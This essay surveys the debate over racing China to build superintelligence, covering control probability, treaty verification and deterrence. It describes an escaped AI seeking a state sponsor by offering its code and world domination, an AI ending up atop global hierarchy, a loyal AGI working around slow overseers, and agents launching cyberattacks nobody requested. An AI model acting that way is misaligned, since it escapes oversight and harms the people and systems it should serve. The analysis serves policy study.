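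An ASI could, however, seek a sponsor. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send foreign governments copies of its source code, engineering instructions and a promise to help them attain world domination. Governments with little to lose would be the best prospects. They would be much like Cortés's local allies, who overthrew the Aztecs but then had to live under Spanish rule.

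The missing sponsor matters most to a state that judges its position only by comparison with its rival's. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), treat military power as zero-sum, so that whatever a misaligned AI gains, humans lose. Suppose that the United States and China start with 100 units of power each and that the total never changes. (The numbers are invented.)

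| Outcome | United States | China | ASI | US lead over China | US lead over the strongest other power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chinese agents take over the US | 0 | 200 | 0 | −200 | −200 |
| Uncontrolled ASI ruins both equally | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 | −200 |
| Uncontrolled ASI ruins the US and weakens China | 0 | 60 | 140 | −60 | −140 |

A takeover by Chinese agents reduces the United States' lead over China by 200 points. Equal ruin leaves that lead unchanged, because China falls just as far. An American government that cared only about its lead should therefore be indifferent between the present and the ruin of both countries, and should prefer that ruin to a Chinese victory. For such a government, the comparison with foreign agents badly overstates what it could lose to uncontrolled AI. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, from Marine Corps University Press,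 describes a scenario that anyone who cared only about the gap between the two sides would have to call a draw. The human race is thrown back into the seventeenth century overnight, and neither side is sure which of them might have won.

Hardly anyone believes this on reflection. John Mearsheimer, the international relations theorist whom Ngo and colleagues cite, holds that great powers compete for relative power because it's the best way to survive. A state that has ceased to function gains little from its rival's collapse. And if the ASI counts as a power in its own right, as the last column assumes, equal ruin is exactly as bad as a Chinese takeover. Rendall and colleagues treat it as one when they warn that an escaped ASI "might itself become the hierarch" of international politics. So a government's answer may depend on whether it sees an uncontrolled ASI as a new great power or as something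 like a natural disaster that hits both countries.

The table's last row shows that the builder's loss can still help the rival somewhat, even though the rival sent no agents. If the damage falls mainly on the builder, China ends up weaker than before but 60 points ahead of the United States. In that case, even a government that counts only relative power has a reason not to build.

### The slow chief executive

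Aguirre's analogy of the slow chief executive is useful because the executive's subordinates are loyal and the only problem is the executive's slowness. Loyalty, which might have solved Vortigern's problem with his mercenaries, therefore doesn't solve the executive's.

In Clark's version of the story, the executive is asleep and hardly ever available. The staff have urgent decisions to make, so they find well-meaning ways to work around the executive, until the company can run at its own pace. Clark, whose employer builds such AI systems, finds this "quite persuasive".

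Aguirre's interactive edition of *Keep the Future Human* also presents the control problem from the subordinate's side. The reader plays a newborn AGI sincerely devoted to its creator, a potted fern. The fern may have left some detailed notes, but it answers only one question a week, so the AGI has to make many decisions on its own judgement, however much it wants to obey.

The analogy is a good argument that loyalty doesn't give a state control, but it doesn't show that the state gains nothing. A company that has learned to work around its chief executive may still make the chief executive very rich. Similarly, an ASI devoted to the United States but much too fast for anyone to direct, correct or shut down might still defeat China and leave Americans pleased with the result.

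The story of Vortigern's mercenaries can't rule this out, because their disloyalty is a premise of the story. Whether an uncontrolled AI is more like the mercenaries or the chief executive depends on what training does to its goals, and neither analogy provides evidence about that.

The executive could also close the company every night, an option the story leaves out. The company would get much less done, but the executive would wake up still in charge. However, competitors that stayed open would take its customers, so the executive would want them all to agree to close as well.

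## The case for restraint by agreement

Many opponents of an ASI race think states are in much the same position as that chief executive, in that holding back is worthwhile if the rival does it too, and perhaps not otherwise. They can hold this view without believing that ASI is uncontrollable, as long as π is low enough, and the other dangers of a race serious enough, that a state would rather nobody built ASI than try to build it first.

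Katzke and Futerman give the fullest version of this view in *The Manhattan Trap*. They start from the racers' premises, that ASI would be decisive and that well-informed states put their own survival first, and try to show that these count against racing. They don't argue for either premise, but they think that anyone who rejects them has no reason to race.

The argument also doesn't require governments to put humanity first. Human extinction would end the United States too, so even a purely selfish state has reason to fear it. Katzke and Futerman therefore don't ask for the kind of sacrifice Arthur Compton was willing to make when physicists discussed whether the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere. Compton said that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

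### Three barriers to winning

To win the race, a state would have to finish its ASI without starting a great-power war, keep control of it, and then stop it from destroying the state's own political system.

The danger of war follows directly from the racers' premises. If an American ASI would put China at America's mercy, and Chinese leaders know this, they have a reason to attack the project before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways in which the United States might escape this danger:

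- China might not have noticed what ASI could do. But then China isn't racing, and the United States has no need to.
- The United States might hide how close it was. It would have to conceal its power use, supply chains and researchers' movements from Chinese intelligence, though even the wartime Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviets.
- China might think its own chances of winning were good enough to let the race go on. But then the race would be so close that the United States had no lead to spend on safety.

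Spying makes things worse for the leading state whether it succeeds or fails. If Chinese agents can steal the work, the Americans are partly paying for China's ASI. If they can't, China has more reason to use force. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a rival would attack, partly because leaders with no experience of ASI may dismiss it as science fiction. But that is a doubt about whether states are well informed, and the argument for racing assumes they are.

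If ASI would give its builder a decisive advantage, losing control of it is also worse and more likely. It is worse because the builder's own forces would be no match for the system either. Someone who expects ASI to decide the fate of nations can't be as relaxed about losing control of it as someone who expects little more than an excellent research assistant.

The conditions that make the prize largest also lower π, though this link is less obvious. An ASI would need a sudden jump in capability to be decisive and to beat rival AI systems only slightly behind it. Such a jump is also the hardest case for control, because methods that worked on one system may fail on a far more capable one, and engineers would have little time to invent new ones.

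Racing lowers π further, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) show with an example in *Against racing to AGI*. If a race doubles the speed of development, each generation of AI is at the frontier for half as long, so researchers have half as long to study it or use it for safety work before a more capable one replaces it. This assumes that the race doesn't bring in enough safety researchers to make up the difference, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competition to draw people away from safety work instead. They add that much safety research aims to find out whether a system is dangerous, which is of little use to a state that can't risk stopping.

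None of this establishes the value of π, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control would be. A racer who began with a π of 0.99 could accept all their reasoning, lower the estimate to 0.95 and keep racing.

### Power at home

If the United States built ASI and kept control of it, whoever gave it orders, whether a company, a project director or a security agency, would have a decisive advantage over other Americans as well as over China. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely. Aschenbrenner hopes to rely on the wisdom of the framers of the Constitution. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version of *The Manhattan Trap*, points out that the framers relied on ambition counteracting ambition. It asks how courts could enforce a ruling against the people who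 controlled an ASI.

One answer is to build an ASI that refuses unlawful orders, as soldiers should. Katzke and Futerman think this would take work in law, ethics and political philosophy as well as engineering, and that a rushed, secret project would leave little opportunity for it. The idea also conflicts with the wish for control, because a government that wanted the highest possible π would, like anyone planning a coup, want a system that obeyed every order.

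This third barrier fits poorly with the premise that states seek only to survive, because a state can survive a coup. It is an argument against racing mainly for people who want to win in order to protect democracy. Amodei and Aschenbrenner say they want this, so Katzke and Futerman's argument does apply to them. It is less likely to trouble Beijing, although Chinese leaders might also worry about which of them would control the AI.

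### An ASI above both states

Rendall and colleagues also describe three risks, though slightly different ones. A state that races might be overtaken, start a war, or lose control of its ASI. The first two risks are familiar from earlier arms races. To explain the third, they use an idea from international relations theory, which calls the world of states anarchic because no authority stands above them. A state with a decisive advantage could replace this anarchy with a hierarchy and put itself at the top. If its ASI escaped, there might still be a hierarchy, but with the ASI at the top and both the United States and China below it.

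Rendall and colleagues note that the arguments for expecting advanced AI to seek power resemble realists' arguments about states. An AI is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it survives and has more resources.

Rendall and colleagues also examine Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to spend part of its lead on safety and then oversee an international safety regime. The plan assumes that China wouldn't attack first, that the United States could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable consequences, and that the United States would care enough about safety to give up part of its lead. They especially doubt the last assumption, since the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" but shown little concern about whether ASI would be aligned.

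They also worry that the least careful developer may decide the outcome for everyone. If ten projects can build ASI and nine decide it's too dangerous, the tenth can still build it. A government can stop companies within its country from competing by cutting corners, but no government can do this to the United States and China. Careful states therefore need some leverage over careless ones, which unilateral restraint doesn't give them.

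### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the game that racers think states are playing and change its payoffs one at a time. The table gives the payoffs to one of two identical states, and only the order of the payoffs is meant to matter.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
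| Count the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Count the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first change makes a race worse for both states, but each still does better by racing whatever the other does, so they remain in a prisoner's dilemma. Warning governments that a race would be terrible may therefore not stop it, even if they believe the warning.

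The game changes only when racing alone becomes worth less than mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that it is worth less, partly because they doubt the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman reach the same conclusion without that doubt, because they think even a lone racer would probably fail at one of the three barriers.

In the last row, a state whose rival races still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. According to the argument for abstaining alone, it should hold back even then. Roussel and colleagues use the name Safe Harmony for the situation in which each state holds back whatever its rival does, and Trust for the trust dilemma. They find that states move from Safe Harmony to Trust as losing control becomes less harmful relative to the benefit of winning.

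Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race, because they don't think anyone could be certain of that. A state that races gives its rival a reason to do the same, so racing because you expect a rival to race can cause the rival to do so.

A state that held back alone would also gain little time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at the same institute as Yudkowsky and Soares, estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A pact between the United States and China that was not enforced in other countries would last perhaps a couple of years.

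### Whose dilemma is it?

One reader of *The Manhattan Trap* objected that it confuses the interests of citizens with those of the state. Mutual restraint may be best for both countries' citizens, while the state, as a rational actor, would do better by racing alone. The government would then face a prisoner's dilemma, even though its citizens face a trust dilemma.

Suppose, for illustration, that citizens value mutual restraint at 10, a controlled ASI at 20 and loss of control at −100. If π is the probability of keeping control, and we ignore the risk of war, racing alone is worth 20π − 100(1 − π) to them, which is more than 10 only if π is above about 92%. A leader who expects to rule through the ASI might value a controlled one at 50, and would then do better by racing alone once π is above about 73%. If π is 80%, citizens would choose mutual restraint, but the leader would break the agreement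 even if the rival kept it.

Katzke and Futerman's third barrier strengthens this objection, because concentrated power harms most citizens but benefits whoever holds it. The objection is weaker if the leader can't be sure of holding that power. A president might well wonder whether the White House or the company that built the ASI would control it.

Another reader thought that commercial pressure at home would overwhelm any interest in cooperation. Roussel and colleagues concede something similar about their own model, which treats each country as a single rational actor. An American governing party has to win an election within four years, and what helps it win may be bad for the country in the long run. The claim that a state prefers restraint therefore needs an argument about the people who run the state, though these objections don't show that governments are in a prisoner's dilemma.

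### Checking that the rival has stopped

Katzke and Futerman can accept imperfect inspections because they assume neither side would want to cheat unless it feared the other was cheating. If some leaders would cheat anyway, inspections would need to be more reliable.

Katzke and Futerman use political science research on why arms control is so rare to judge how hard such an agreement would be. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but not so much that they endanger its security. This is easiest when military uses of a technology look different from civilian ones and the technology isn't widely used across the economy and the armed forces. General-purpose AI meets neither condition, so they don't expect arms control to work for AI as a whole. They think artificial superintelligence would meet both, because a project to build it would need enormous data centres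 and nobody's economy yet depends on it.

Some readers disputed this, arguing that AI may well become superintelligent gradually, with each version useful enough to sell. An ASI project would then look much like an ordinary AI company until quite late. Another reader relayed a suggestion that China could hide a data centre inside a steelworks that already draws enough power.

Specialists also find verification difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that rogue data centres would be difficult to detect and recommends tracking the chips instead. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that well-hidden data centres, such as those underwater, and training spread across many small sites would be hard to find with the usual methods.

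If a state can hide an ASI project, that also affects the first barrier. Katzke and Futerman argue that because secrecy is difficult, a rival would discover the project and might attack it, but could also check compliance with an agreement. A state that can hide its project is less likely to provoke a war, but rivals also have less reason to trust its promise not to build.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows what serious checking might involve. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips in those facilities.

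These limits would affect much more than secret superintelligence projects. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released before the draft was written, took about four times as many operations as the ban would allow. People could keep using existing models, but companies couldn't train new ones on that scale. An agreement strict enough to verify would therefore restrict a good deal of commercial AI, which makes political support harder to win than Katzke and Futerman suggest. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't yet exist.

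Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites the START treaties, under which the Americans and Soviets let each other monitor nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He doubts that leaders would accept similar monitoring of AI today, but thinks they might if they came to see it as the only way to avoid a catastrophic race.

### If ordinary computers are enough

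The more serious objection is that an agreement based on chips will stop working. Engineers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Rendall and colleagues expect this will eventually let people build ASI on widely available hardware. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make ASI development harder to control.

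Barnett reports estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Under the draft treaty, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would escape monitoring once developers could train an equally capable one with 10²². That would take a little over four years at the slow end of Barnett's range and less than 14 months at the fast end. The treaty's members could keep lowering the thresholds, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. Barnett thinks this kind of control would probably be infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough for training.

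Developers can also get around a limit on training by letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers, or by training a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

The draft treaty would therefore restrict research as well as chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 measures that could help verify such restrictions, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and sting operations. Small experiments would still be hard to detect. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find all the world's clusters of that size. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) likewise concludes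 that only very tight limits on computing would slow such research dramatically, and recommends combining them with laws.

Researchers are easier to watch than small clusters. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of them matter at the frontier. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need bigger, more visible clusters to test them. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its present level. If progress slowed in proportion, which is a generous assumption, cutting effort to a tenth would stretch those four years to about 42, and the 14 months to about 11 years.

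All this assumes that humans do the research. An AI system that can do it instead is much easier to copy and hide than a team of scientists. Barnett adds that nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. Training a model may take 10,000 chips or more, but running it takes only a few. If the two powers sign only after somebody has built an AI that can automate AI research, neither can be sure that the other hasn't kept a copy.

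Algorithmic progress therefore limits how long an agreement could last, and makes an early agreement more valuable than a late one. But the objection doesn't show that a state should race now. A ten-year delay would be valuable if researchers used it to raise π, and much less valuable if they learned nothing about control.

Rendall and colleagues think that joint work on safety might succeed even where limits on development fail, since neither power wants the other to lose control of an ASI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that help prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. This made Americans safer by helping the Soviets keep control of weapons aimed at the United States.

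## The case for building first

Most people who want the United States to build ASI before China also fear losing control of it. They rarely defend building a system they know nobody can control. They think π is well above zero or that a Chinese ASI would be about as bad for Americans as an uncontrolled one, and often they think both.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei denies that misaligned AI is inevitable or even probable "from first principles". He thinks predictions of an AI takeover assume a machine that relentlessly pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers instead find that models pick up many humanlike personalities from their training text, and that later training mostly selects among them. Amodei concedes that some of these personalities could be paranoid or violent, and that the risk is real. But he believes "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully.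 Someone with this view can agree that an uncontrollable ASI would be worthless to its builder and still want to build ASI, because they expect to control it.

### A lead to spend on safety

*Situational Awareness* compares a lead in ASI to the American lead over Iraq in the Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops had had time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in ASI could be just as decisive, because automated scientists would get through decades of military research in that time.

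Aschenbrenner would also use the lead for safety. He expects the most dangerous period to be the intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. At some point the United States might have to pause AI development for six months, or move much of its computing power to alignment research. If it had a two-year lead, it would still be 18 months ahead after a six-month pause, but with a two-month lead it would end up four months behind, and he expects that in that case it wouldn't pause.

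Racers like Aschenbrenner therefore want time to raise π, as advocates of restraint do, but the two groups disagree about where to get it. Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He notes that the arms control of the 1980s left the Americans and the Soviets with thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. If both had disarmed completely, one could have dominated the other by secretly building a few bombs. He thinks a treaty against ASI would carry the same risk, because a secret project that got a few months ahead might win outright.

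But if a few months can decide everything, a government would find it very hard to give up six months of its lead, especially without knowing exactly how far behind its rival was. The lead may also be too short. If the nearest Chinese company could catch up in about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a six-month pause would use up all of it. Aschenbrenner accepts that a state in a close race has "no margin at all for safety", and that even the winner of such a race would probably regret it.

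He thinks that the United States could have a comfortable lead but is throwing it away. In 2024 he judged the AI companies' security so poor that China could easily steal their methods, or even a finished model, and then run its own intelligence explosion with less caution. China could also build the power stations that the largest data centres need, since in a decade it had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

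Much of Aschenbrenner's advice is therefore about slowing China down. He wants the United States to guard its AI companies against spies, keep its data centres out of dictatorships and restrict chip exports. A state could do all of this without hurrying, and hurrying uses up the time a lead is meant to provide. So the argument for a healthy lead supports holding a rival back more than racing, although a rival held back may be less willing to sign an agreement.

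### Winning first and offering terms afterwards

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union broke up and left the democracies without a serious rival. Arena Magazine's *Life Liberty and Superintelligence*, a friendly account of the essay, calls the goal "long-term hegemony".

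Amodei set out the plan again in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He writes that a country with powerful AI fighting one three years behind would be like Second World War Marines fighting medieval swordsmen. Members of the coalition would share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny them to adversaries, and help defend one another. They would keep increasing the benefits of joining and the disadvantages of staying out until, ideally, the whole world had joined.

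Aschenbrenner would wait until the United States was clearly going to win, then offer China a deal. The United States would leave China's internal affairs alone and share the peaceful benefits of ASI, and China would accept safety rules and limits on who could build it. Amodei's terms would be harder for Beijing to accept, because his coalition would require its members to reject AI-powered repression, which the Chinese Communist Party might see as a demand to give up power.

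Under either plan, the rival has to accept the terms instead of attacking. Aschenbrenner would make his offer when the United States was about to become unbeatable, which is also the last moment when an attack could work. He knows this. In a note he predicts a "big incentive" to disable an enemy's ASI data centres before they produce something like an impenetrable missile defence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think that China "would not sit idle" while an American project prepared to dictate to it. They point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. (Their own proposal, MAIM, relies on threats of this kind.)

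A generous deal might prevent an attack, but only if China believed the United States would keep it. A country that can dominate everyone can also break its promises, so the stronger the United States became, the less China could trust its guarantee. The United States could make the guarantee more believable by leaving China able to retaliate, but then it wouldn't have the complete superiority the plan relies on.

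Aschenbrenner says this approach has worked before, with nuclear weapons. The United States helped other countries with peaceful nuclear technology, and in return they agreed not to build bombs. The timing gives his argument little support. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the terms and tested its own bomb in 1949. When countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, five already had nuclear weapons, and the treaty let all five keep them. Russia also kept its nuclear weapons after 1991. Great powers have made agreements while they could still destroy one another, but there is little precedent for one accepting terms that left it defenceless.

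A catastrophic failure to control an ASI would also harm a coalition's members and non-members alike, as Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* points out. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why the United States should expect to control an AI powerful enough to outweigh differences in industry, energy and alliances. Katzke and Futerman warn that even if it did keep control, lasting superiority abroad could help a dictator at home. Aschenbrenner worries about this too, since a robotic army that always obeys would never join a coup or rebellion against the dictator.

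### What changed in 2026

Amodei has changed his mind about how fast to build AI, but not about who should lead. In January 2026 he wrote that if companies in democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that he didn't see how anyone could convince them to stop. In June, Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. On 12 September Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

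Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the code-sharing site Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

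He still thinks the pause some people called for in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. Models were then too weak to deceive or manipulate people significantly, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two spent studying current models could greatly reduce the danger. In other words, he thinks π depends on time, which brings him closer to people who want restraint by agreement.

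Amodei's plan has three parts. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic has promised to do this regardless of what other companies decide. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Amodei says the United States could follow this plan without losing its lead.

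In effect, Amodei proposes to use part of the lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner said a leader should. The reaction suggests that this would be hard. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Donald Trump, who had responded to the calls for a slowdown that week by posting "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (also quoted by Rendall and colleagues). If a president thinks that way while his country is ahead, it's hard to see him giving up six months during an intelligence explosion, when winning would look closer and the rival more frightening.

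By December, Amodei was willing to consider a temporary halt if other major countries joined, but he doubted it would last, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*. He preferred broader measures, including chip export controls.

Aschenbrenner doesn't seem to have publicly revised his argument. He later founded an AI investment fund, which manages more than $1.5 billion according to a course page from Aalborg University.

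### The more careful builder

Another argument for racing is that if somebody is going to build ASI, everybody is safer when the most careful builder finishes first. A state can accept this argument without wanting dominance or thinking that life under its rival would be terrible. Suppose the United States would have a 70% chance of keeping control of its ASI and China a 50% chance, and that whoever finishes first can stop the other from building. Then even people in China have less to fear from a loss of control if the United States finishes first.

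Amodei has long made this argument about companies. He thinks that rushing AI would be reckless, but that staying out of it could leave authoritarian governments in charge of the technology. He therefore wants Anthropic to build carefully, succeed commercially and push its competitors to compete on safety as well, a strategy he calls a "race to the top".

Tegmark describes a camp within AI safety that wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members argue that superintelligence is inevitable, so their own group should be the one to build it. Any group can make this argument about itself. If each of two governments believes it is the careful one, both will race, and at least one of them will be wrong.

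Racing can also make a builder less careful. If the race cut the American chance of keeping control from 70% to 45%, an American victory would be more dangerous than a Chinese one with a 50% chance of control. The argument holds only if the builder is careful and still finishes first, even though care takes time. It therefore works best for a state that already has a large lead.

It is also unclear whether the Americans are more careful. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because he thought it more cautious, left the industry in September 2026. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to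 the public. But Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is genuine.

Someone with a financial interest can still be right about who is most careful, but the interest is a good reason to have an outsider check the claim. Amodei's embedded evaluators could do some of that checking for companies. Washington and Beijing have no similar arrangement for checking how careful the other is.

### If the rival will build anyway

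In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. The obvious objection is that countries that ignored the ban could still build superintelligence while the others held back. Some critics of racing accept this point. Bauschard, for instance, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

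American AI companies see one another in a similar way. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among them that progress may soon have to slow, although any company that slowed alone would fall behind. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading companies signed a petition asking Washington to support an international way of slowing development. Unlike the two countries, the companies have a government that could make them all slow down.

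How much a state loses by abstaining depends on what its rival would then do. If the rival would certainly lose control of its own ASI, abstaining doesn't hand it a victory. A racer who argues that China would win has to believe that China could control its ASI. The United States would then probably have a fair chance of controlling its own, unless Chinese developers knew something that American ones didn't. So this argument fits well with the racers' belief that control is possible, but badly with the view that it is hopeless.

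The rival may also not be racing. Rendall and colleagues find little sign, at least in public, that China is trying to beat the United States to ASI. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story that China is racing. Even the American government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

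Aschenbrenner would say that China's apparent lack of interest could change quickly. In 2024 he expected Beijing to "wake up" once AI brought in vast revenues and began to automate software engineering. American planners can't assume that China will stay uninterested, but they also have to consider that an American sprint might itself change China's mind.

Even if China is certain to build, the argument counts against abstaining alone, but not against offering to hold back if China does, which is what Katzke and Futerman want. It is a stronger objection to Tegmark's view that each state could hold back out of self-interest.

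### "Better dead than Red"

During the Cold War, some Americans said they would be "better dead than Red", meaning they would rather risk nuclear war than lose to communism. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race could reason the same way and accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. They think this would be a mistake and would like governments to stay close to the standard Arthur Compton set for the first atomic test, at most a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere.

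Officials can accept a double-digit risk without believing the slogan. Suppose a government counts losing control as a loss of 100 and having its own controlled ASI as no loss, and is certain to be defeated if it doesn't build. It should then accept a 10% risk of losing control if it counts defeat as a loss of more than 10, so it can take the gamble even if it thinks defeat is far better than death. To stick to Compton's standard, it would have to count defeat as a loss of no more than 0.0003. Few governments see defeat that way, though Compton may have.

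The government should accept much less risk if defeat is possible but not certain. If defeat would be a loss of 50 but has a one-in-five chance of happening, the government should again accept at most a 10% risk, rather than the 50% it would accept if defeat were certain. Officials who treat "lagging behind a rival" as defeat will therefore accept much more risk than their own values justify.

Whether this attitude makes sense for a state that wants to survive depends on what has to survive. If it's the population, defeat is usually much better than ruin. Most Germans and Japanese lived through the defeat of 1945, and both countries were prosperous again within a couple of decades. Aschenbrenner replies that a dictator with ASI could remove every threat that has ended past dictatorships, which would make defeat permanent. Permanent defeat would be worse than the defeat of 1945, but it would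 not be extinction.

If the goal is for the state to survive as an independent power, defeat and loss of control may be equally bad, as Katzke and Futerman assume. The government should then choose whichever course is less likely to end its independence, even if that course carries a risk well above 10%. A leader who expects to be shot after a defeat might reason the same way, even if the citizens would much rather surrender.

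A government that took the slogan literally would build even if π were zero, so long as building was the only way to stop its rival from winning. This preference is internally consistent, but a state that puts survival first can't hold it, because that would mean choosing certain destruction over a defeat that some of its people would survive.

The slogan also made more sense about nuclear war than it does about ASI. An American president who seemed willing to risk nuclear war could hope that the Soviets would back down and there would be no war. Willingness to risk losing control of an ASI might also frighten a rival, but it doesn't make the ASI easier to control.

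States might also take the gamble more than once. Hendrycks and colleagues liken several powers gambling this way to "global Russian roulette". If two countries each run a 15% risk, and the risks are independent, there is about a 28% chance that at least one of them loses control. A single country that runs a 10% risk with each of five successive generations of AI has about a 41% chance of losing control at some point. An official who accepts the first 10% risk because a rival is close behind will probably hear the same argument for accepting the second.

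## Strategists who doubt that ASI would decide the contest

That argument only works if finishing second would be a catastrophe. Aschenbrenner thinks it would be, and Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument before explaining why a state still shouldn't race. Some strategists don't accept it. They think ASI would matter a great deal but doubt that it would let one nuclear power dominate another.

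Several of these strategists wrote papers for the 2025 RAND and Perry World House volume by Kreps and colleagues. Its contributors disagree about how dangerous a race would be, and one, Miles Brundage, is about as alarmed as anyone in the debate.

### Deterrence against an enemy with ASI

The political scientist James Fearon makes the most direct case. He writes about AGI but uses the term for everything from today's models to superintelligence, so he intends his argument to cover ASI too.

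In Fearon's account, nuclear weapons changed war because a country can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before 1945, a determined great power could have overrun a country like that unless another great power defended it. Now that North Korea has nuclear weapons, no country can invade it safely, however rich or well armed. An ASI that made the United States several times richer wouldn't change this, because those weapons, not a lack of money, deter an American invasion.

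Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side usually won wars between great powers. Fearon thinks a crisis between nuclear powers is like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one.

To escape this, a state would need ASI to let it either destroy all its enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike or defend against them almost perfectly. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Suppose the enemy has 200 weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is only about 13%. Even at 99.9% per weapon, there is an 18% chance that at least one survives.

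(That calculation assumes that each weapon survives or not independently of the others. A single cyberattack that disabled the whole arsenal would be another matter, which is one reason Fearon wants states to keep their nuclear systems rigorously disconnected from outside networks.)

The enemy would also respond, for example by building decoys or keeping missile submarines in a large inland lake where no foreign navy could hunt them. If ASI produced a missile shield that let nothing through, the enemy could smuggle small bombs into the other country's cities, as traffickers do with drugs. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

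These countermeasures would take time, and Katzke and Futerman think ASI would be decisive only if it came with a sudden jump in military power. But the attacker would also need time to field new weapons, and the defender's submarines are already at sea. Fearon points out that a brilliant weapon design has to go through factories, training and thousands of small decisions before an army can use it.

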